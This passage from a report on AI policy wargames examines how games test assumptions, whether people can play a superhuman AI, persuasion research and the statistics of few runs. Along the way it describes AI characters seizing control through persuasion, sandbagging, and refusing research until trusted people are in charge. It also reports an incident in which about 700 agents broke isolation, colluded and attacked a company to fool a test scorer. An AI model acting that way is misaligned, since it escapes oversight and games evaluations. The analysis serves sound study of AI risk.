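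Writing a scenario without any players can have a similar effect. The AI Futures Project argues in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) that many proposals for handling AGI run into difficulties when somebody tries to write a plausible story in which they improve the world. The project followed its own advice in *AI 2040*, a detailed story in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, presented as a recommendation and not a prediction. Somebody who had worked on it for months said in a discussion of the project's plan that gaming it out had revealed a huge number of crucial considerations. His claim is easy to believe, though he was not a neutral judge.

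A game has an advantage over a written story here. An author who wants a treaty to succeed can write that Brazil signs it, but in a game someone else decides for Brazil and may refuse for a reason the author never considered.

Organisers can find out how much of the result was already in the scenario by writing down, before a run, what they expect to happen and why. They learn little from results they predicted from the rules alone. A surprising result deserves a closer look, though it may come from an error in the rules.

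### Changing one premise at a time

CSER describes Intelligence Rising as a way for decision-makers to stress-test their assumptions. It can test the assumptions of the players, who may discover that a policy they favour fails in the game. The designers' assumptions are part of the rules, so a game tests those assumptions only if somebody changes the rules.

The simplest method is to run a game as designed, then rerun it once for each important premise, changing only that premise. The report can then list the conclusions that held in every run. The table applies this method to Kwa's second game. The first row is the result he described, and the other rows are invented.

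| Premise changed | Did missiles destroy data centres? | Did China get a pause? | Did the AIs win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | No | Yes |
| The game starts two years earlier | Yes | Yes | No |
| China has as much computing power as the US | Yes | Yes | No |
| The AI's goals are harmless | Yes | No | No |

If the results looked like this, the destruction of data centres would be the only one that held under every change. "A cautious China cannot get a pause" would need the qualification "if it starts late and with less computing power". "The AIs win" would depend on all three premises, and a headline that left them out would mislead. Each row would need several runs, because a change of players alone might change the result.

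Changing one premise at a time can miss premises that matter only in combination. An earlier start, for example, might help China only if it also had more computing power. With six premises and two settings for each, changing one at a time takes seven versions of the game, while covering every combination takes 64. Running 64 versions of a four-hour exercise is impractical, so designers have to choose which pairs to test.

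In the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) present five written scenarios based on two questions: whether AI that automates research makes progress fast or gradual, and whether one actor or several control advanced AI. Each scenario has two endings and a section that lists its assumptions. They say they want to clarify how assumptions shape the outcome, not predict a single one. Game designers could use the same two questions to build four versions of one exercise. Intelligence Rising and the AI Futures exercise have both mostly explored fast progress.

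The best premises to vary are those that informed people dispute. Readers of *AI 2040* disagreed about whether limits on giant data centres would be enough to hold back superintelligence. One feared that researchers would find and publish a method efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another replied that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of computing power. If the first reader is right, a game in which only the owners of giant data centres can build superintelligence makes a pause look much safer than it would be. The designers could add a die roll each turn that might make such a method public, and see whether the pause still held.

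Designers may not notice their most important premises, so they also need critics. One reader of the AI Futures Project's plan pointed out that it seems to assume that, by 2028, American politicians will see AI and the rivalry with China as a single problem, as people in AI safety do. The reader also found no mention of Washington simply taking over the AI companies, which could be popular because the public dislikes them. A team that wanted to run the plan as a game could start by giving the American player a president who treats China and AI as separate issues and who can seize the companies.

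## Can a person play a superhuman AI?

Designers can vary a game's president, starting date or chip supply, but they cannot recruit a player with superhuman intelligence. They have worked around this in several ways, each of which limits what a game can show about AI.

### A track, a script or a player

In Intelligence Rising, AI is a technology the teams build on the technology tree. It can end the game, but it makes no moves, so nobody can bargain with it or catch it lying.

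In September 2025 Sentient Futures, an organisation concerned with the welfare of animals and other sentient beings, brought 19 leaders of the animal movement to Warsaw for a three-hour game adapted from the AI Futures exercise. The roles included governments, AI companies, meat producers, campaigners, funders and the media, but apparently no AI. During the game, vegan employees at an AI company went on strike over the use of its technology in animal farming, with some success. After the second of four rounds, an announcement informed players that American companies had built AGI. This made the strikers replaceable, and the US government ordered the company to fire them. The game didn't need an AI player to show this effect, because the strikers would lose their bargaining power whatever the AI wanted.

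In the RAND exercise that Smith and colleagues describe, the rogue agents follow a script and cannot respond to the players.

The AI Futures Project has a person play the AI. Adler's character became more capable each round, including at training AIs more powerful than itself, while his own abilities stayed the same. He writes that his plans are "probably all worse than what an actual superintelligence could dream up". The gap between player and role is therefore widest in the last rounds.

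A person playing the AI can at least respond to the other players. If the president offers the AI a deal, the player has to accept it, refuse it or pretend to accept it. Green's tests suggest that this kind of interaction makes role-playing more accurate than thinking alone. But the players in those tests had human roles, so the finding may not apply to someone playing an AI.

### If a person can win, could a stronger mind?

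Adler's admission suggests an argument for taking the games more seriously. If an ordinary person can take over the world from the AI's position, a mind that plans better could too, so the person's success sets a lower bound on what the AI could achieve. By this reasoning, if AI players won 12 of 20 runs, a real AI in the same position would win at least 60% of the time.

The same reasoning works in chess. If a club player can win a position against a grandmaster, the world champion could win it too. But this assumes that the club player chose all the moves himself, that the champion wants to win, and that the champion faces an opponent no stronger than the grandmaster. All three assumptions are doubtful in a game about AI.

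Even if those assumptions held, the argument would work in only one direction. If AI players lost all 20 runs, the lower bound would be zero, which is uninformative, because a superintelligence might have found a plan the players missed. So an easy win for the humans, like the one in Kwa's first game, is not very reassuring.

### Who gave the AI its powers?

*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a post from the newsletter The Real AI, describes an exercise in Washington based on *AI 2027*. The AI went rogue openly, and the players responded by unplugging all the servers in every country. This took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. In a discussion at the end, the players largely agreed that this AI would probably outmanoeuvre everyone, by tricking people, by hacking, or by "something we'd never even think of", and concluded that they had lost.

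By this account, nobody playing the AI had to find the winning plan. The humans lost because they believed that a superintelligence would beat them, and many of them probably believed that before they arrived. They may be right, but the game is not evidence for it. The post's author points out a smaller and more useful finding, that when the players switched off every AI, they also removed the ones that might have been able to compete with the fugitive.

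Other runs probably mix things the player does with things the facilitator allows. The AI's player might really persuade the president's player to hand over the country's cyber defences, then say he is breaking into a Chinese data centre and leave the facilitator to decide whether he succeeds. If nine of the 12 wins depended on at least one ability the facilitator granted, and the other three only on what the player did in the room, the lower bound would fall from 60% to 15%. Organisers could calculate this figure by listing, after every win, the steps that somebody had simply allowed.

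The other nine wins are still useful as conditional findings of the form "if an AI can do this, it can win". Whether an AI can do it has to be tested outside the game. There is now some evidence on hacking, because real AI agents broke into a company in July 2026. Nobody has comparable evidence that an AI could outwit every intelligence service at once.

### Human motives

A superhuman AI could do whatever a human player did, but it might not want to. In the AI Futures exercise, dice determine the AI's values, but a person still has to act them out. That person may be drawn to having the AI escape, because it makes a better story than an AI that stays helpful for the whole four-hour game.

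In one game, a well-meaning Western AI kept announcing that it was deliberately underperforming. Its own side was horrified and took it for a traitor, but the player explained afterwards that he had been ensuring a smooth transition. The AI's behaviour sounds like that of a person with a sense of humour. In another game, the Trump administration had taken over the AI companies, and the American AI refused to do any more research until people it trusted were in charge, as many human researchers would like to do.

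In a third story, the AIs in the game all had goals that conflicted with what people wanted, and they refused to build superintelligences because they did not think they could control them. This idea is more serious. It comes from the AIs' situation rather than the players' personalities, since an AI that cannot align its successor has the same reason to fear it as people have.

Adler's character put its own survival first, which is easy for a human to act because most humans feel the same way. It would be much harder to play a mind that exists in thousands of copies and treats the loss of one as minor. Players will tend to play a clever, ambitious human instead. This matters a lot for claims about how often an AI would try to take over, but less for claims that it could.

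### Are the opponents too easy to beat?

In Adler's game, one man represented AI safety and had half an hour a round to notice deception. In reality, many teams of researchers would be looking for it with automated tools. In Kwa's second game, the American companies' safety tests missed the AI's desire for power because they mainly checked for blatant misbehaviour, which the AI would have avoided anyway. Real companies can spend far longer on their tests, but Kwa doubts that this would be enough. As far as he knows, there are no good tests for power-seeking or persuasion, and it is hard to build realistic situations in which to test for them.

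In other ways, players are harder to beat than real institutions. They know the game is about dangerous AI, so they suspect the AI from the start. They can also act together quickly. The players in Washington unplugged the world's servers within months, while real governments would have to negotiate the shutdown, pass laws and enforce them against owners who objected.

Nobody knows which of these errors is larger, so the AI player's win rate in the games is not a lower bound on a superhuman AI's chance of winning. But a single win can show a route to control that does not require superhuman intelligence. If an AI player gains control because the American and Chinese leaders both rely on the same adviser, any AI as capable as a person could try the same thing, and security officials can check whether their own leaders rely on an adviser in this way.

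### Persuasion in games and in experiments

Persuasion is the one superhuman ability that a player might demonstrate at the table, because the other players are real people who can change their minds. After his second game, Kwa thought an AI could effectively take over by persuasion quite early, before it was superhuman at it. Past a certain point, everyone who matters needs AI advisers to keep up, and the AIs can use any conflict between those people to advance their own goals. Persuasion could also undo safeguards, because an AI that follows its written rules and accepts correction is still dangerous if it can influence the people who write the rules. But Kwa is not sure that AIs will be as persuasive in life as in the games.

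*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people that bear on his doubt. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text message, typically for 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they chose the topics and researched them in advance. The table shows how far each group of humans moved ratings, compared with a non-political chat, and how much further the AIs moved them.

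| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. An AI increased the average donation by 21p, and canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased it by 7p. So there is now experimental evidence for the games' premise that AI can out-persuade experts, at least in writing.

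The AIs seem to have won by volume. They wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AIs write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters, the AIs did no better than debaters who had received coaching. The AIs made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down, and accurate claims were hardly more persuasive than inaccurate ones. A person playing the AI is limited in much the same way as the slowed-down AI, so he probably understates how persuasive a real one would be in writing. The lower-bound argument therefore looks fairly sound for this one ability.

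Other results count against a takeover by persuasion. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AIs' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The participants were also talking to strangers about matters on which they had no decision to make. A president deciding whether to give an AI control of a weapons system has far more at stake, and she can ask a chief of staff she has known for twenty years. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the AIs may not have the same advantage over persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts. In a game, the person playing the president may have met the person playing her chief of staff only that morning. The AI then has much less competition, which is a good reason to share Kwa's doubt.

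The key question is what effect constant conversation with an AI has. Kwa's AIs talked to leaders constantly, while each conversation in the experiments lasted minutes, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or compound it. They also note that, in mass persuasion, how many people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is. The AIs in Kwa's game advised everybody, so their reach was enormous. A government could find out how many of its senior officials rely on the same company's model, even if it doesn't yet know how persuasive that model is.

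### One player for millions of copies

After Kwa described his second game, a reader objected that one to four AI characters were too few. The reader expected an AI's goals to come mostly from its operator's instructions, which differ from copy to copy. The world would then contain thousands or millions of equally clever AIs with different goals.

Someone involved in the game replied that computing power is distributed very unevenly. All the AIs in a large company's data centres run on nearly the same instructions, and in the game the five largest groups of AIs controlled about 90% of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people. On this view, it is reasonable to simplify the AIs to a few major characters and a crowd of minor ones that cause trouble and give warnings. The AIs used by the general public did not change the outcome much, though they might have if there had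 been a pause.

The reply is convincing about power, but copies with the same instructions won't necessarily act as one. A player who decides to hide a plot decides for every copy at once. Suppose that 1,000 copies know about the plot and each has a 0.2% chance of telling a human. If they decide independently, the chance that none talks is 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 13.5%, so the plot will probably leak. If they are so alike that they all decide the same way, the chance of a leak is only 0.2%. A single player represents the second case, and the difference could change the game's outcome.

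Kwa's group captured part of this. The AI player often had AIs with different instructions conflict with each other, and during a power struggle at an American company, it mattered who controlled the computers and wrote the instructions.

### What real agents did

The Hugging Face incident allows a comparison with AIs that no human was playing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research sent three researchers to OpenAI to study it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill, each meant to be isolated from the others. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack.

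Some of this resembles the games. The agents cooperated without being told to, one handed out hundreds of assignments, and agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their task. But their motive was much narrower than those of most AI characters. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, as part of a wider effort to fool it. In a post about the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Some agents risked failing their own task to get information for the group, which is close to the opposite of Adler's character.

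At least one exercise came closer to this. Its AI had a mixture of values, partly following its written rules and partly cheating for short-term reward. One player called the mixture optimistic and the game unrealistic.

The incident doesn't fit either side of the argument about numbers. Hundreds of agents acted together, but most of the tens of thousands never used the message board. The *Brief independent investigation* also describes an agent that judged the activity malicious and decided not to take part. A single AI player would have no natural way to represent that agent. Designers could give the dissenting copies to a second player, who would decide whether to warn anyone.

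The agents were also fast. The first message on their main board dates from the evening of 8 July, the attack began on the 11th, and it was winding down by the 12th. A round in the AI Futures exercise covers a few months, so all of this would happen within a single round, and the human players would hear about it afterwards.

One incident can't show what a more capable AI would want. These agents were in a hacking test, and many of those that started looking for ways to cheat had accidentally received impossible tasks. The researchers covered only about a week, and they had to rely heavily on AI tools, which they say are often unreliable, to read some 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI set the scope and could redact non-public information, though the researchers say the redactions left out nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. Still, designers can learn from the incident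 that an AI may do serious damage while caring about little beyond its score, and they could add that to the motives the dice can assign.

### Helping the player

Organisers can't make the person playing the AI smarter, but they can provide more time, more people and more information. Six experts could play the AI together and prepare for a week, while the president's team gets half an hour a round. The AI's team could also see everyone else's moves before choosing its own. A facilitator who simply grants the AI a superhuman ability learns nothing about how it would use its intelligence, whereas a team with these advantages has to come up with a plan that other people can examine. Organisers could also increase the advantages from run to run and see when the human side starts to lose. The AI's team would still be far less capable than a superintelligence, but closer to one than a single player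 with half an hour.

An AI could also play the AI. AI has already played a government in an Arctic wargame for NATO defence attachés. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), a report on the game from a national security institute at George Mason University, describes the AI as behaving like a highly rational state, which in certain circumstances could underrepresent leaders' psychology and political volatility. This would matter less if the AI were playing another AI. But today's models have learned about rogue AI largely from what people have written about it, so their plans might be as unoriginal as a human player's. Organisers could give the same briefing to a person and a model and compare their plans. Any plan that only the model produced would be worth careful study by people who defend computer networks.

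## Which AI futures are hard to put on a tabletop?

Tabletop games rarely explore the many possible AI futures that have no opponent, unfold over decades, or mostly affect people whom nobody at the table is playing. A rogue AI, even one played badly, at least gives the other players an opponent to respond to. Other futures are harder to play because a game has few seats, lasts a few hours, proceeds in turns, and can contain only what the people in the room can imagine.

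### Who gets a seat

For the first two years of their project, Avin and colleagues ran looser games in which players chose their own roles, including militaries, weapons makers, health services, campaign groups and the United Nations. In one game, three players acted as the presidents of the United States, China and the EU, and the facilitator decided the results of their actions. The game ended in 2035 with 17.1% unemployment and a population that was mostly content, thanks to social services such as a universal basic income. Nobody played an unemployed person, so the facilitator had to guess how content the population would be.

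Adding teams leaves the facilitator less time for each one. A facilitator with ten minutes to resolve a turn could spend 75 seconds on each policy action with four teams, but only 30 seconds with ten. Designers therefore include only the most powerful parties. This is sensible, but it makes an agreement to slow down AI research look easier to enforce than it would be. If the four teams in Intelligence Rising agree to slow down, the agreement covers everyone in the game who can do AI research. In reality, a start-up could carry on, a developer could publish a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that anyone could run and modify it, or a smaller country could invite in companies that wanted to escape the agreement.

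Giving people seats in a game doesn't guarantee that their concerns will matter in it. Campaigners had seats in the game that Sentient Futures ran for the animal movement, but every run moved towards war between the United States and China. The campaigners fought the spread of AI-run Chinese chicken farms in Africa, where shoppers cared more that the chicken was cheap and available. One player said that the usual strategies of social movements "didn't have time to play out". That is plausible for a three-hour game, since the European Union agreed to ban bare battery cages in 1999 and the ban took effect only in 2012. The drift towards war may also come from the AI Futures exercise that Sentient Futures adapted, which starts with a race between the two countries.

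### An economy that slowly stops needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a future that is especially hard to put on a tabletop. It argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through a long series of small improvements in AI, without any AI seizing power. Companies and governments look after people partly because they need workers, customers and taxpayers. This need weakens as AI takes over more of the work. A company that keeps human managers may lose business to one that doesn't, and a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters. Losses in one area cause losses in others, because whoever controls the economy can pay for media and lobbying.

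Prosperity can hide disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people's share of wealth and power shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they become worse off. In an invented example of how the first can lead to the second, the economy grows by 8% a year while workers' share of income falls steadily from 60% to 20% over 20 years and then to 5% over the next ten.

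| Year | Size of the economy | Workers' share | Workers' total income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| 12 | 252 | 36% | 91 |
| 20 | 466 | 20% | 93 |
| 30 | 1,006 | 5% | 50 |

A game of six two-year turns would end in year 12, when workers earn about 50% more than at the start, so the players would conclude that they had managed AI fairly well.

A facilitator could add a score for human influence, but coarse scores miss slow changes. Suppose the score starts at five and influence falls by 3% a year, or about 6% per two-year turn. After one turn the score is 4.7. If she rounds to the nearest whole number every turn, the score stays at five forever.

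The players are a bigger obstacle. Somebody plays the president and makes the president's decisions, so a person is still in charge of the United States when the game ends. In the future that Kulveit and colleagues fear, a president might still hold office but sign whatever an AI had drafted for her. A designer could represent this by letting players hand decisions to an AI. Each team might start with ten kinds of decision, such as hiring, taxation and military targeting, earn a point a turn for each one it handed over, and lose three points for each one it took back. The number of decisions handed over would mean little, because the rules reward players for doing so. The organisers could still learn which decisions players refuse to give up, and whether rival teams can agree to keep the same ones.

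Players would probably object that people would fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, makes the same objection to Kulveit and colleagues and to a similar account by Atoosa Kasirzadeh. He argues that both describe a society sliding towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition", as each effect of AI makes the next one worse. He thinks fear of powerful AI could itself cause upheaval before the AI arrives, much as a rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail if customers rush to withdraw their money.

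Kulveit and colleagues can reply that voting and consumer choice are among the powers they expect to weaken. The dispute is then partly about timing and whether people would resist while they could still win. In the invented figures, workers have little to complain about in year 12, while they still have a good deal of power, and by the time they have plenty to complain about, in year 30, they have little power left. A game could explore this if an economic model supplied the slow trend. Organisers could run one game starting in year 12 and another starting in year 30, with players representing unions, finance ministers and AI companies, and compare what the unions win.

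### What players can't do in a turn

The future depends heavily on whether alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend, turns out to be easy or nearly impossible. Players can decide how much to spend on making AI safe and whether to hide a worrying result, but they can't do the research during a turn, so a dice roll or a facilitator's ruling determines how hard it is. This is a fair way to treat something nobody knows, but even a hundred runs of the game wouldn't improve our estimate of the odds.

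Rapid technical progress is also hard to play. Avin and colleagues found that as AI opened up more lines of research, the number of options could overwhelm players. Some chose at random, some quickly picked a target that seemed good enough, and others aimed for one distant technology. Avin and colleagues think the game's rules were part of the problem, but that real developers may face the same difficulty. I doubt the players' confusion is much evidence of that, because a real laboratory can put hundreds of people on many projects at once.

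Organisers could include a little real technical work, for example by giving two researchers a small AI model with a planted flaw to look for between turns. If they missed it, their team might deploy a dangerous system because of a real oversight rather than a dice roll. Their success or failure would be poor evidence about superhuman AI, but the other players would see how slow such work is and how uncertain its results are.

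### Futures that players reject or never think of

Players can also refuse to believe in a future. In Intelligence Rising, they resisted the idea that one company could capture most of the world's wealth. They may have been right, because a company that rich would face taxes, lawsuits and a government that could use force against it. But people are bad at judging rapid growth. Suppose a company receives 0.1% of the world's income and its share triples every year. After six years, or three turns of the game, it receives 73%. The doubtful assumption is that a company could keep tripling its share for six years. That depends on its competitors, its supply of chips and what customers can afford, so players can't rule it out just because the result seems absurd.

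But they can prevent it in the game by breaking up or nationalising the company, and a facilitator who also finds the idea absurd will probably let them. If no such company appears in the game records, that is only weak evidence that none will appear in reality.

Avin and colleagues cite 1970s research that found people reject forecasts that differ from their own, yet accept historical events they would have dismissed beforehand. To counter this, they ask players to make about one action in ten something the players think has only a 10% chance of happening.

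Players' improvisation brings unlikely ideas into a game, but only those that somebody in the room can think of. In the Sentient Futures game, a frustrated donor tried to assassinate the American president, apparently at a player's own initiative. Players can improvise an assassination because they know how angry people behave, but they can't improvise a scientific discovery without making it. They can also fail to foresee human behaviour. By Nimitz's account, officers at the Naval War College gamed a war with Japan for years without thinking of kamikaze attacks.

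### Quiet futures and good ones

Avin and colleagues, following Armstrong, say that role-play is useful when, among other conditions, people expect large changes and the decision-makers are in conflict. They also sped up their game's timeline, partly to make it more dramatic. In almost every game, players kept putting as many resources as they could into more advanced AI, even when earlier advances had caused trouble. So the games hardly ever cover futures in which AI progress stalls or AI spreads slowly through ordinary offices, and the share of games that end in disaster doesn't indicate how likely a quiet future is.

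Games run for practice may need a crisis, but officials also need to know what harm their precautions would do if the crisis never came. If a government gives itself emergency powers against rogue AI and no rogue AI appears, companies and citizens still have to live with those powers for years. Organisers could test for overreaction by giving some groups an alarming report that later turns out to be false. If those groups also seized companies or bombed data centres, the plan they were following would be dangerous even without a rogue AI.

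Games almost never cover the years after a good outcome, when governments have to decide who owns the profits from AI and how people without jobs should live. Some games reach a good outcome, as when the United States led a successful pause in Thomas Kwa's first game, but play usually stops once players sign an agreement or survive a crisis. The years afterwards would have enough conflict for a game, since people would disagree fiercely about how to divide so much wealth, but designers have been more worried about catastrophe.

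### Longer, larger and narrower games

In a longer game, slow changes have time to matter and players have to face the consequences of their decisions. Ten four-hour sessions with the same ten people would take 400 hours of their time, compared with 40 for a single session. If each player had a 90% chance of attending any session, all ten would be there only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Real events in AI could also make the scenario outdated before the last session.

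Large games can include more of the people usually missing, and Avin and colleagues have run events with up to 70 participants. But the extra players need real power, or they will spend the day watching the American and Chinese teams. For example, players acting as voters could replace the die that decides American elections in Intelligence Rising, and the president's team would have to win them over. The voters would need to include people who don't work on AI, since a group of AI researchers might vote mainly on AI safety.

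Narrower games leave out the crisis that usually dominates play. The designer Randy Lubin has been working on a game about AI, automation and the future of cities that covers employment and housing, according to Lux Capital's *The Challenges of Complex Risks in Game Design*. Sentient Futures has considered requiring more of the players' actions to concern animals. This would give campaigners time to try their strategies, but it could also mislead them. If a confrontation with China would push animal welfare off the agenda, a game without one will make their campaigns look stronger than they are.

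### What other methods do better

Economic models handle slow change and extreme wealth best. The table of workers' incomes is a very simple economic model, and Kulveit and colleagues drew on economic simulations for one of their charts. A researcher can run a model thousands of times, changing the growth rate or the speed of automation each time, for less than the price of one workshop. But she has to assume how quickly workers' share of income will fall, and the model includes strikes only if she adds them.

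Written scenarios can describe a future that players would reject, because the writer doesn't need anyone's agreement, but this is also their weakness. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents gradual loss of control as a flowchart: capable AI comes into widespread use, people lose their paid work, and they can no longer afford to live. Readers can follow the steps and look for places to intervene. But the last step happens only if governments don't support people who have lost their jobs, and someone playing a finance minister would probably provide that support on the first turn.

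Workshops can give quiet futures as much time as dramatic ones. In July 2026, 46 people from AI companies, unions, civil society and international organisations met in Washington to consider two AI futures, according to Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* (2026). Both were set in 2030, one after slow AI development and the other after fast development (Partnership on AI, *Steering AI's Economic Impacts Before They Arrive*, 2026). Participants looked for steps worth taking in 2026 whichever future arrived. Because they worked backward from fixed endings, nobody could make a hostile move to disrupt a plan, so a step that looked wise in both futures might still fail against a determined opponent.

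Forecasting tournaments, which ask many people for probabilities and score them later, are the best check on the tendency of games to favor dramatic events. One common score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. If no AI crisis occurs by the deadline, someone who gave it a 60% chance scores 0.36, and someone who gave it 10% scores 0.01. Players in a game aren't penalized this way for expecting a catastrophe. But tournament questions need clear answers and deadlines, and a gradual loss of influence doesn't happen on a particular date. Forecasters could instead predict measures such as workers' share of national income.

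Forecasting tournaments also depend on somebody thinking of the right question, and games can help with that. In the Sentient Futures game, the US government took away some animal groups' tax-exempt status after farming companies lobbied against them. Forecasters in a tournament could estimate how likely that is to happen by 2030.

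## How many runs are needed, and can games be run as experiments?

Organisers usually run a game only a few times. RAND ran its rogue AI exercise four times and its exercise about a Chinese information campaign seven times. Elementary statistics shows how little so few runs can establish.

### What a few runs can rule out

Even if none of the seven groups in the information campaign exercise had advised the president to strike China, such advice could still be common. If 35% of all possible groups would give it, the chance that none of seven would is 0.65⁷, or about 5%. By convention, statisticians rule out a rate only if it would produce the observed result less than 5% of the time, so seven runs without that advice would rule out only rates above about 35%.

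| Runs in which the event never happened | Highest rate the runs leave open |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 7 | 35% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 43 | 7% |
| 300 | 1% |

The same reasoning applies to events that happen every time. All four groups in the rogue AI exercise wanted a back channel to Beijing. But if only 47% of groups would want one, all four would still want one about 5% of the time (0.47⁴).

Intelligence Rising has enough games for a tighter limit. No team in its 43 games held back its most advanced AI over safety worries. If every game had offered that choice, the true rate of holding back would probably be below 7%. That rate applies only to this game, with its rules and sort of player, and real companies could hold back far more often.

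Comparing two versions of a game takes many more runs. Take the experiment in which a briefing blames either an AI or China for an attack, and suppose that 30% of groups would mobilise troops in the first case and 60% in the second. If researchers ran five groups of each kind, then about one time in four they would see no difference, or a difference in the wrong direction. To do better, they could accept a 5% risk of finding a difference that isn't there and ask for an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of runs needed in each group is then:

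n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and p̄ is their average. With rates of 30% and 60%, the formula gives 42 runs in each group, or 84 in all. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising took more than four years to run about half that total. If the rates were 30% and 45%, each group would need 163 runs, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of runs needed.

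### Why 120 players can count as 39

Organisers sometimes report how many people played instead of how many games they ran, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Eight people who play at the same table for four hours hear the same arguments and face the same events, so their questionnaire answers afterwards will tend to be alike.

Statisticians measure this likeness with a correlation, which is 0 if players at one table agree no more than strangers would and 1 if they always give the same answer. If N people play in games of m players each, and the correlation is ρ, they carry as much information as this many independent people:

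N ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If 120 people play in games of eight, and the correlation between players in the same game is 0.3, they count as about 39 independent people (120 ÷ 3.1). The same 120 people in 30 games of four would count as about 63. Adding players to each game helps very little, since a game of eight counts as 2.6 independent people and a game of 20 as only 3.0. The large games of Intelligence Rising at effective altruism conferences, with up to 60 players, therefore added much less evidence than their attendance suggests.

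If the outcome is a decision that the whole group makes together, each game supplies one observation, however many people were in the room.

### The International Crisis Wargame

Some researchers have built games for this kind of analysis. Schechter, Schneider and Shaffer (2021), in *Wargaming as a Methodology*, argue that wargamers' guild-like communities have often resisted social science methods. They say games could answer broader questions if designers prioritised repetition, control and generalisable results. Their example is the International Crisis Wargame, which 580 people played in 115 teams.

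In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer used a wargame to study whether cyberattacks on the networks that control nuclear weapons make nuclear war more likely. Many scholars had argued that a state that suspects its network is vulnerable might launch its missiles while it still can.

Each team of four to six randomly grouped players acted as the cabinet of a fictional country, Our State, and its members chose roles among themselves. In the first scenario, a neighbour of equal strength, Other State, stirs up an uprising in a border region, claims the territory and threatens to defend it with nuclear weapons. In the second, Other State invades and considers using nuclear weapons first. For each scenario, the team chose from a list of 16 actions and wrote a response plan explaining its aims. Each player then filled in a survey. The session took about three hours.

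The researchers varied only two handouts. One told the team whether it had an exploit, a way of hacking into Other State's nuclear command network that would probably prevent Other State from launching. The other told the team whether its own network had a matching vulnerability. The researchers randomly assigned each team one of the four combinations.

| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
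|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, only teams with the exploit did, and no team cited fear about its own network as the reason in its plan. Many players with a vulnerability said it made them more cautious because they doubted their missiles would launch. But vulnerability also led some teams to give launch authority to junior commanders or automate it, which created a different danger.

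Testing both handouts at once was efficient because every team counted in two comparisons. If the four combinations were about equally common, roughly 58 teams had the exploit and 57 did not, which is enough to detect a difference such as 30% versus 60%. Each combination had only about 29 teams, which is too few to detect that difference.

The table gives stronger evidence that the exploit affected nuclear use than that it affected nuclear alerts. About nine teams used nuclear weapons, and all of them had the exploit. If the exploit made no difference, that would happen about once in 500 experiments (0.5⁹). The gap in nuclear alerts is only 10 to 13 points, a difference that groups of this size would often show by chance.

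Schneider and colleagues conclude that the exploit made players overconfident. That is harder to establish, because the handout said the exploit had a high probability of success, so players who relied on it were believing what the designers had told them. Teams without an exploit provide better evidence of overconfidence. In the second scenario, a little over 30% of them planned a cyberattack on the enemy's nuclear network, although nothing in their materials suggested that it would work.

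The players came from 11 locations, including Thailand, Norway and Argentina. Seventy-one per cent were American, and 56% had at least 15 years of professional experience, though only about one in six claimed nuclear expertise. The Hoover Institution's *Wargaming and Crisis Simulation Initiative* publishes the materials for hosting the experiment, so others can repeat it with different players.

In early 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, ran a similar trial on the effect of AI, using crisis games that varied what players knew about how far a rival power had built AI into its national security system. All the players had at least ten years' experience in national security. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that the rival's level of AI had no observable effect on their strategy. The weight of such a finding depends on the number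 of games. If an outcome had a 30% chance of occurring in one group's games and a 60% chance in the other's, a trial with 12 games in each group would miss the difference about 70% of the time.

### SIGNAL

Another way to get enough runs is to put the game online. Sandia National Laboratories, which works on American nuclear weapons, and researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built SIGNAL as both a board game and a browser game. *Experiences with SIGNAL* (Whetzel, Fabian and Lakkaraju, 2021) describes how it works.

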